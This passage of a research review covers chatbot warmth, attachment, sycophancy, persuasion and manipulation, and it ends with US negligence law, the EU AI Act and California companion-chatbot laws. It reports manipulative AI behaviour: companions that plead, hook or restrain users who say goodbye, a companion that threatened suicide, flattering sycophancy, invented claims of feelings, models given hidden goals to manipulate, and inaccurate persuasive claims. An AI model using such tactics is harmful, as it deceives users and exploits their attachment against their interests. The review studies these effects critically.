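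The main trial enrolled 2,028 people. Participants chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones in the main trial. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

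| Outcome | Friendly minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 |
| Separation distress (sadness when the week's chats ended) | +6.04 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |

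People therefore grew more attached to friendly chatbots without finding them more useful. But these figures compare friendly chatbots with cold ones, not with the unchanged model, so part of each difference may come from making the chatbots colder, as in the experiments on flattery.

Steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score on standard tests rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range of settings, but their friendlier versions probably agreed with people more too. Some participants may have felt understood because the chatbot took their side.

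People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot relied on it more than people who debated policy. They scored 8.61 points higher on reliance, which meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it had said. This was about three times the effect of friendliness. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, perhaps because friendly chatbots seemed to know people anyway. Even without memory, the friendly versions scored 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember participants.

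### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to seek it out. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes without enjoying them much.

In the first session, participants rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change. Companies that choose a chatbot's manner by surveying users after one conversation will overestimate how much people will like a friendly chatbot later.

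Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions. It rose about 0.9 points a week faster with the friendly versions than with the cold ones, a difference that was only just significant (*p* = .045). Most of the overall increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The study paid £12 an hour, so some may have regretted losing the income as well as the chatbot, though pay cannot explain the difference between versions. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood, especially by the friendly chatbots.

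Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's ratings over time and found that 23.0% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a signal of dependency. Friendly chatbots produced one extra case for every 23 people (about 4 percentage points) compared with cold ones. Friendly chatbots discussing personal matters produced one extra case for every 11 people (about 9 points) compared with cold ones discussing policy. However, the classification used only the direction of each trend, so it could include people whose ratings hardly moved, and it is at most an early warning of dependency.

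Talking to a friendly chatbot put people in a slightly better mood, but this benefit shrank over the month. Friendliness did not improve emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are consistent with only very small average effects over a month, though particular groups, such as very lonely people, could still have gained or suffered.

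Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy debates helped a little and the personal conversations had no effect. That comparison is weaker evidence because participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

### Moderate friendliness had the largest effect

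Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at a setting of +0.5. At +1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it, perhaps because so much emotion from a machine put them off. A rule that restricted only extremely friendly chatbots would therefore miss the ones people became most attached to.

Ordinary products may already be close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched a setting of 0.28. These figures depend on one language model's judgement of replies to 100 prompts, and they don't cover models from 2026.

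### Goodbyes and beliefs

To measure attachment through behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down. Participants could finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. They reported much more separation distress than those who did not (65.6 points versus 35.9), so politeness was probably not their only reason.

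Goodbyes were most common at moderate friendliness, but the overall difference between friendly and cold chatbots was not significant, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The test is good evidence that people become attached to chatbots, but weaker evidence that friendliness is the reason. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, although the two groups came from separate trials.

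Compared with talking to the cold versions, a month of friendly conversation also made AI in general seem 11.01 points more conscious to participants, and increased their belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings by 4.93 points. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. A single session had no detectable effect a month later on the belief that AI is conscious or has feelings, or on the desire for future companionship.

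### Is attachment without benefit manipulation?

The best argument that relationship-seeking is manipulative is its effect on beliefs about consciousness. Being assigned a friendly chatbot made people more likely to think that AI systems are conscious but gave them no better grounds for thinking so, because all five chatbots were the same model with different amounts of one vector added. Relationship-seeking in the trials also included claims of lived experience, which a language model does not have in the way those claims imply. Under the working definition, a message that uses such claims to win affection misrepresents the reasons for feeling it. Noggle's account also supports this conclusion if people come to want something more than they think they have reason to.

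On the other side, people enjoy many things that don't improve their scores on a depression questionnaire, such as detective novels and gossip. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and on average still saw it as more of a tool than a friend. Feeling sad when a month of conversations ends isn't in itself a harm. Attachment often outlasts excitement in healthy friendships too, although those usually bring people closer, while these participants felt less understood over time. Calling this manipulation on Barnhill's account would require some sign that the influence typically works against people's interests, and the trial found no harm from friendliness to participants' average health.

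There is a stronger case against calling attachment itself manipulation, because attachment is an effect that can have honest causes. A chatbot might ask how a user's interview went, or it might falsely say it lay awake worrying about it. The steering vector combined both kinds of behaviour, so the trials cannot show which one made people attached. Testers could count false claims of feeling or experience separately, and a trial that removed only those claims would show how much of the attachment depends on them.

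The participants also did tasks that test influence more directly, including weekly discussions with the chatbot about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues reserved the results of those tasks for a separate paper. Those results are more relevant to manipulation than separation distress is, because they concern what a friendly chatbot can get people to do.

### Voice style and other long trials

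In a four-week trial, OpenAI and MIT tested whether a more engaging voice makes people dependent (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper drew press coverage for suggesting that long daily use could reduce socialising. According to the revised summary, none of the assigned conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

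Heavier users had worse outcomes, but, as explained earlier, that does not show that the chatbot caused them. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two voice styles could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

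People can also become regular users of products that don't act friendly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Chatting had no significant overall effect on their social health. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

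*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a less reassuring result, that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. This is a claim about mediation, so the caution explained earlier applies.

### Companions that plead

Some companion apps pressure users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some very long ones.

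The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges it sent a farewell, and two people classified the app's reply, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six tactics. Of these manipulative replies:

- 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon
- 21% implied that leaving would hurt the companion
- 20% pressed the user with questions
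- 16% hinted at something the user would miss
- 13% described restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm
- 3% ignored the farewell

Some replies used more than one tactic. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none, and including it lowers the average to 31%. No real users were leaving, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". The most common tactic is also the mildest, since a human host might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness. If that tactic were not counted, roughly a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative.

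To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange with one of these replies (the neutral one was reworded) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

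| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

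All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The hook had the largest effect, adding about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds, which the paper describes as up to 14 times more engagement.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not significantly change enjoyment, so enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. The hook worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship. Among 250 people who kept writing after one of the tactics, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. Others were annoyed or alarmed, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

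The plea kept people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral farewell, yet it greatly increased their intention to quit. The hook kept them longest and caused no detectable backlash. Companies that want to retain customers therefore have a reason to stop their companions from pleading, but not to remove the hook. Under the working definition, the hook is manipulative when the companion has nothing worth adding, because it exploits curiosity about a message that does not exist. In a later summary of this research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative intent. Teaching users to recognise the hook might therefore protect some of them.

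### Persona or business model?

The experiment with Jessie separates a friendly persona from a manipulative tactic. Jessie was designed to behave the same way in every group until the farewell, where only the tactic differed, so the tactic accounts for the extra time. Even the neutral reply kindly wished the user a peaceful day, so a companion can evidently be friendly without trying to stop people from leaving.

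It is harder to explain why some real apps plead and others do not. The six apps in the audit differ in both their characters and their sources of income:

| App | Farewells met with a tactic | Characters | Income features at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Many | Adverts and paid extras |
| Talkie | 57% | Many | Adverts and paid extras |
| Replika | 31% | One companion | Paid extras |
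| Character.ai | 26.5% | Many | Paid extras |
| Chai | 13.5% | Many | Adverts and paid extras |
| Flourish | 0% | One companion | No adverts or paid extras |

Replika and Flourish both offer a single supportive companion, but only Replika's pleaded with users, which suggests that a friendly persona is not enough to cause pleading. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, which fits the view that the business model matters more. But it is only one app, and its focus on wellness may have shaped its persona as well as its business. The ways the apps earn money also don't explain the differences among the other five. Chai earned money in the same ways as PolyBuzz but used the tactics less than a quarter as often.

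Companion apps pursue engagement in ways that have nothing to do with a character's personality. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five of these apps and found that every one had designs that served the company at the user's expense. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advert when the user opens a chat and suggests similar characters when they close it, while Linky offers slot-machine games. All five apps also had very humanlike designs, so the audit can't separate the effect of the persona from that of the business.

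Other cases suggest that the persona is the cause. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave. Another user had modelled that companion on a mentally ill character from a book, which explains the threat better than a company script does. When a student whose romantic companion was ChatGPT said he was tired of studying, it replied by wondering whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Models learn from human writing, in which lovers often plead, so a model playing a lover may plead without any instruction from the company.

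Chen and Hiniker connect such behaviour to the companies' need for profit, but users' accounts and chat excerpts can't show why a model wrote something. Phone notifications are better evidence of commercial design, because an app can send them only if its developer built that function. One participant received notifications from her AI companion while she was visiting her boyfriend, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?"

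"Scripted" may therefore be the wrong word for some of these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training for engagement, developers' prompts or unintended effects of fine-tuning. Most plausibly, a humanlike persona makes pleading likely, and the business model affects whether the company removes it. Flourish's result suggests that companies can remove it.

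Researchers could test this by running the farewell audit on the five steered versions of Llama from the relationship-seeking trials. No one earns money from longer conversations with those versions. If the friendlier ones pleaded more with users to stay, friendliness would predict pleading even without a commercial motive. If none pleaded, the next step would be to give the same characters to models trained with and without a reward for keeping users talking.

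## Personality compared with facts, tactics and personal fit

A chatbot can influence users through its personality, but also by offering facts and arguments, using tactics such as appeals to guilt, or tailoring what it says to each user. If these other methods matter much more than personality, a rule about warmth or assertiveness would not affect most of AI's influence.

### A model told to manipulate

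Akbulut and colleagues tested tactics in nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or compared two health supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their view again. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

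- **Told to manipulate:** The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Hidden goal only:** The model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and orders not to deceive people or invent information.
- **Cards:** There was no AI. People turned over cards whose contents favoured one side.

Participants then made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition, staking a small bonus on their investment plan, or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

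In the policy conversations, a language model acting as judge found at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of replies when the model being judged had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The only other conversations in which the researchers counted cues were simulated. The rates there were 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% when the model's only task was to help the simulated user decide. Giving a model something to promote can therefore make it more manipulative without any instruction about its personality.

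The table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed with the goal switched sides:

| Topic | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the share of replies with a cue more than tripled when the AI was instructed to manipulate, but the share of people who switched sides rose by only 3 percentage points. The researchers measured four outcomes for each of the three topics: switching sides, strengthening an existing view, and two kinds of action. The two AI conditions differed significantly in only 3 of these 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health, and none of the 3 involved people's actions.

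Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful. But the model told to manipulate did at least as well as the other on all 12 outcomes, so manipulation may add a small effect that most of the separate tests could not detect.

Efficacy also includes honest persuasion, probably a lot of it, because the model with only a hidden goal used few cues in the policy conversations and still influenced many people. Some of its influence may have come from just having a conversation, since the comparison group read cards instead of talking to a neutral chatbot.

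### Which tactics went with a change of mind

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs where it maligned others or encouraged doubt about their surroundings, for example by questioning the news media. No cue was significantly linked to what people did.

These are correlations, and the researchers report no correction for the number they tested. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and if all were tested, one or two would be expected to look significant at the 5% level by chance. The direction of causation is also uncertain. The model may have appealed to fear and guilt because someone was resisting its arguments, in which case the tactic would be correlated with failure without causing it.

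The counts are unreliable for borderline cases. The automated judge classified about 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a set of difficult ones. When experts reviewed a few of the difficult replies, they agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance would predict, and they agreed with ordinary raters even less. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to remain despite such errors, but the findings about single tactics may not hold.

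A manipulative tactic can work badly. The result for guilt fits the farewell experiments, in which a companion's plea kept people only briefly and made them much more inclined to quit the app.

### The levers of political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the best evidence on what makes AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, most of which had instructions to persuade them of a given position. The persuasive conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with having no persuasive conversation.

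They then compared the things that a developer or user could change:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict opinion change (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
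| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.43 |

The baseline for facts and evidence is a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Some more personal approaches did worse than this baseline, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the other person's views and experiences.

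The more persuasive versions supplied more information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Among models trained by large companies, the number of claims accounted for an estimated 75% of the differences in persuasion between conditions.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary warmth or assertiveness, so their results do not show that personality has no effect. The two versions of GPT-4o may have differed in manner as well as content, because the same stage of training shapes both. But the results for the other methods show that a model can become considerably more persuasive without being told to be friendlier or more commanding.

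The gains came with lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 one. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of all the levers would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations using that combination contained about 22 checkable claims, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition.

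The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Invented evidence is still manipulative under the working definition, and a test of the model's personality would not reveal it.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion. However, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such demanding political conversations outside a paid study. Personality could matter more to that choice than to persuasion itself. Friendlier chatbots are more engaging, at least at first, so a warm manner might lead people to hear arguments they would otherwise have avoided, without making the arguments any more convincing. An experiment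 that pays everyone to have the conversation cannot detect this effect.

### The same arguments in a warmer tone

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested warmth more directly by holding the arguments constant. The study asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to address the risks of a flood barrier. Participants then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which used prepared arguments to suggest that the experts had exaggerated them.

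The assistant was either neutral or warm. The warm version greeted users, praised their questions and used emojis. The assistant's explanations were also either plain or tailored to the person's work, studies or hobbies, for example by using nursing analogies for a nurse. A treatment check confirmed that people noticed both differences.

The neutral assistant with plain explanations reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but adding both left it about the same. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that personal references suit a warm assistant better than a neutral one.

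The 7-point losses are uncertain. They were only just significant, the study was too small to detect effects of that size reliably, and they were no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. It is safer to conclude that warmth gave the assistant no advantage.

The assistant's personality made no detectable difference to decisions either. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. No comparison group read the same arguments from another source, so it is unclear how much of this was due to AI. The decision also had no correct answer, so the switches were not necessarily mistakes.

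This agrees with the charity experiment and with *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which notes that a fundraising chatbot's style can change trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

### Matching the user's personality or opinions

Perhaps no single personality persuades everyone, and persuasion depends instead on whether the chatbot resembles the user. People tend to like others who are similar to them, so an introvert might trust an introverted chatbot more.

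*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, first released in November 2025, tested this with 1,000 people in the UK. Each spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration, with a version of GPT-5 that was extroverted or introverted and argued for or against it.

The extroverted and introverted versions of the chatbot changed opinions by almost the same amount, 0.198 and 0.200 points on a five-point scale. Participants rated the extroverted version as warmer (3.42 out of 5, against 3.03), so they noticed a difference in manner. Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's had no effect on opinion change. It also did not make the chatbot more popular, since introverts trusted the introverted version less than extroverts did.

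Matching opinions had a much stronger effect on what people thought of the chatbot. People rated a model that shared their view as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, but their opinions moved more when the model disagreed with them. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because people who start with a strong view often give a more moderate answer the second time, whatever happens in between. The researchers could not separate that drift from persuasion because they had no group that skipped the conversation. Even so, the result is further evidence that people's ratings of a chatbot are a poor guide to its influence.

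A chatbot that agrees with people can make them more certain that they are right, as happened in the experiments on flattery. A test that only checks whether people change sides would miss this effect.

Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits*, from May 2026, makes a stronger case for matching. It reports the experiment from *Vibe Check*, in which 150 people planned a trip to New York with a chatbot whose personality was low-key, moderate or exuberant. Smit Desai, who led the research, says the findings leave room for "innovation as well as manipulation".

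Northeastern University researchers gave a chatbot low, medium or high levels of all five personality traits at once. People liked and trusted the medium version more than the low one, and ratings were also higher when the chatbot's traits were closer to the user's. But most people are closer to the middle of these scales than to the ends, so the medium version was also the best match for most users. After the researchers controlled for which version people had used, similarity made a significant difference only to trust, and only barely (*p* = .049). They did not measure whether anyone followed advice or changed their mind, so the article's statement that the study highlights how easily chatbots can manipulate behaviour goes beyond the evidence.

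### Personalised messages

A chatbot can also adapt its arguments to a user's age, job or beliefs. Studies of this disagree, largely because they make different comparisons.

The best-known positive result comes from a debate experiment with 900 people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human debater without it. Because both the debater and the information differed, this comparison cannot show how much the information contributed.

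Yazan and colleagues describe a similar problem in a series of political experiments. In three, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. In a fourth, which included people who received untailored answers, its advantage was no longer significant. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned personalisation at random in a very large sample and found a gain of 0.43 points.

Tailoring messages to psychological traits may work better than tailoring them to demographic facts. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people were more willing to pay or donate when messages matched their psychological profiles. One explanation is that tailoring an argument to someone's age or occupation makes it more appealing only if they consider that fact important to who they are.

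Personalisation can also backfire. In both studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), fundraising appeals tailored to the wrong group did worst. Appeals tailored to the right group raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two. Until recently there was little evidence on personalisation, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested it. On present evidence, personalisation has a small average effect in political conversations, and larger effects depend on knowing something that matters to the user.

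### Whether a developer could have known

These differences are a problem for the fourth premise, that effects carry over to new models, tasks and users. In Google's investment task, Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal roughly tripled the odds that people would switch sides (an odds ratio of 3.05). In the health task, 46% of people switched after reading the cards, so the same odds ratio would predict about 72% with the model. Only 41% switched, fewer than with the cards.

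Akbulut and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the model's safety training on health may have made it stick rigidly to its instructions, and participants who talked to the hidden-goal version rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 in finance. Second, the health cards were unusually convincing, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Neither reason involves a personality score, and a developer would have had trouble anticipating either without running the test.

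Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. On policy and health, people in India were more likely to take the actions they were offered, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read cards, and the policies and funds differed between countries, so they don't show that the AI's own effect varied by country.

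Users within one country also differ. In the flood experiment, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it. A company could therefore be wrong to rely on informed users to protect themselves.

Differences between models may be the largest of all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for harmful positions when asked, for example on radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, more than its predecessor did. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new version will behave like the last one.

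The fourth premise is still plausible in a narrower form. A developer that tests its own model on the tasks and in the countries where people will use it can know roughly what effects to expect there.

Some companies now do part of this testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps it as a category of misuse, with a threshold that Google DeepMind describes as exploratory. The threshold is meant for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, possibly causing severe harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a section on harmful manipulation.

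Such a threshold covers what a model can do for someone who wants to manipulate people, while the claim about personality is about what a chatbot does to its users when nobody has asked it to manipulate them.

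## What the law requires, and where it stands

Google DeepMind wrote its own threshold for harmful manipulation and can change it. The law can limit a company from outside, either by making it pay after someone is hurt or by banning a design in advance.

### Negligence and defective products

Suppose the user who stopped taking their blood pressure tablets had a chatbot that praised the decision, and later had a stroke. To win a negligence case in the United States, they would generally have to prove five things:

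- **Duty:** The company owed its users reasonable care.
- **Breach:** It fell short of that care, for example by not testing whether the chatbot endorsed dangerous decisions.
- **Cause in fact:** The stroke would not have happened without the breach. This fails if the user would have ignored a warning anyway.
- **Proximate cause:** The link is close enough to hold the company responsible. A stroke qualifies more easily than a car crash on the way to hospital.
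- **Injury:** The user suffered a harm that the law compensates. Bad advice alone is not enough.

Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable company would have expected the harm, affects duty, breach and proximate cause. The harm is foreseeable if the company could have predicted that praising people for stopping their medication could injure someone in roughly this way, even if it could not have predicted this particular stroke.

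Under product liability law, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. In many states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. California juries can find a defect if a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

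A chatbot with a cooler tone that still told users they were right would be a weak alternative design, because tone had no detectable effect in the flattery experiment that varied it separately. A less sycophantic chatbot would be a better alternative. The prompt that made four recent models less sycophantic but no colder suggests that this design is feasible now, but a court would want to know whether it was feasible when the company released its product.

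### Would experiments make harm foreseeable?

Freel and colleagues argue that if experiments showed that a personality makes people disclose or comply more, those effects would be foreseeable, so a developer who used that personality without safeguards may have breached its duty of care.

This is a good answer to the common defence that nobody can foresee what a model will do because nobody fully understands how it works. A drug company can know that a pill causes nausea without knowing why. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) mentions a new state law, AB 316, that removes a related defence in civil suits against AI developers and users. They can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute foreseeability and causation.

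Causation is where the argument is weakest, because an experiment measures an average effect and a court has to decide what happened to one person. In an invented example, 3 in 1,000 users of a neutral chatbot suffer some injury, compared with 4 in 1,000 users of a warm one. The chance that warmth caused a given injury among the warm chatbot's users is:

(4 − 3) ÷ 4 = 25%

Civil courts usually require proof that something is more likely than not, so this evidence would not be enough by itself. The risk would have to more than double, to at least 7 in 1,000, for the chance to exceed 50%. The calculation assumes that warmth protected nobody and that the user was typical. Other evidence can change the answer for a particular person, and in chatbot cases the full record of the conversations is often an unusually good source of it.

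The effects in the trials so far are mostly too small to pass this test. For example, the month-long trial of relationship-seeking found a 4-point gap between friendly and cold chatbots in an early sign of dependency. If that gap means rates of about 25% and 21%, friendliness would account for only about one in six of the cases among people with friendly chatbots.

The other gap is that those cases were not injuries. Freel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment would not measure serious outcomes such as self-harm. They call small disclosures and acts of compliance early indicators that could escalate in areas such as mental health, but their experiment does not test whether they do. A developer could therefore know that warmth increases sharing without knowing whether it leads to suicide.

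Experiments could still help a plaintiff prove breach. If a company saw results like these and released the chatbot without further tests, a jury might find that careless. Freel and colleagues' proposal to make developers record and justify personality traits and A/B tests may therefore matter more in court than the compliance results.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union bans some manipulative AI outright. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of these elements are present:

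- **Technique:** The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- **Distortion:** The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **Changed decision:** People decide something that they would not otherwise have decided.
- **Significant harm:** The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

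The Act may cover flattery that nobody planned, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The distortion can be an effect rather than an aim, and according to the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewarded them, which resembles the leading explanation of sycophancy. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

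Harm is the hardest element to satisfy. A companion's "before you go" hook can be a manipulative technique, but an extra 82 seconds of chat is not significant harm. The confident false answer about two medicines could easily cause serious harm, but an honest error is not a deceptive technique. A chatbot that habitually praised people's reasons for stopping their medication could plausibly meet every element.

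Freel and colleagues cite legal scholars who find the Act's idea of manipulation imprecise and the causal link hard to prove. The link is easier to prove than in a negligence case, because the Act covers harm that is "reasonably likely" and a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. This makes average effects from experiments directly relevant. The preamble also includes harm that accumulates over time, so months of small influences could qualify.

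A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires the same distortion and harm, but no manipulative technique. The list does not include loneliness or grief, although companion apps are especially likely to attract lonely and grieving users.

Negotiations in 2026 over amending the Act were mainly about delaying the rules for high-risk systems and banning tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. They were not about rewriting the manipulation clause.

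### Laws on companion chatbots

California's first law on companion chatbots, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers products based on their personality. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law does not regulate personality itself, but it requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

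Legislators also tried to regulate outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064* describes an early draft of another bill, which covered chatbots that could foreseeably cause a child to develop a harmful emotional attachment. Legislators narrowed the bill to the most harmful behaviours, but it would still have barred companies from offering children any chatbot "foreseeably capable" of them, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors.

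The law that Newsom did sign, on 10 September 2026, relies more on a list of behaviours. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, and Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that even OpenAI supported it. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing certain things with users under 18, including:

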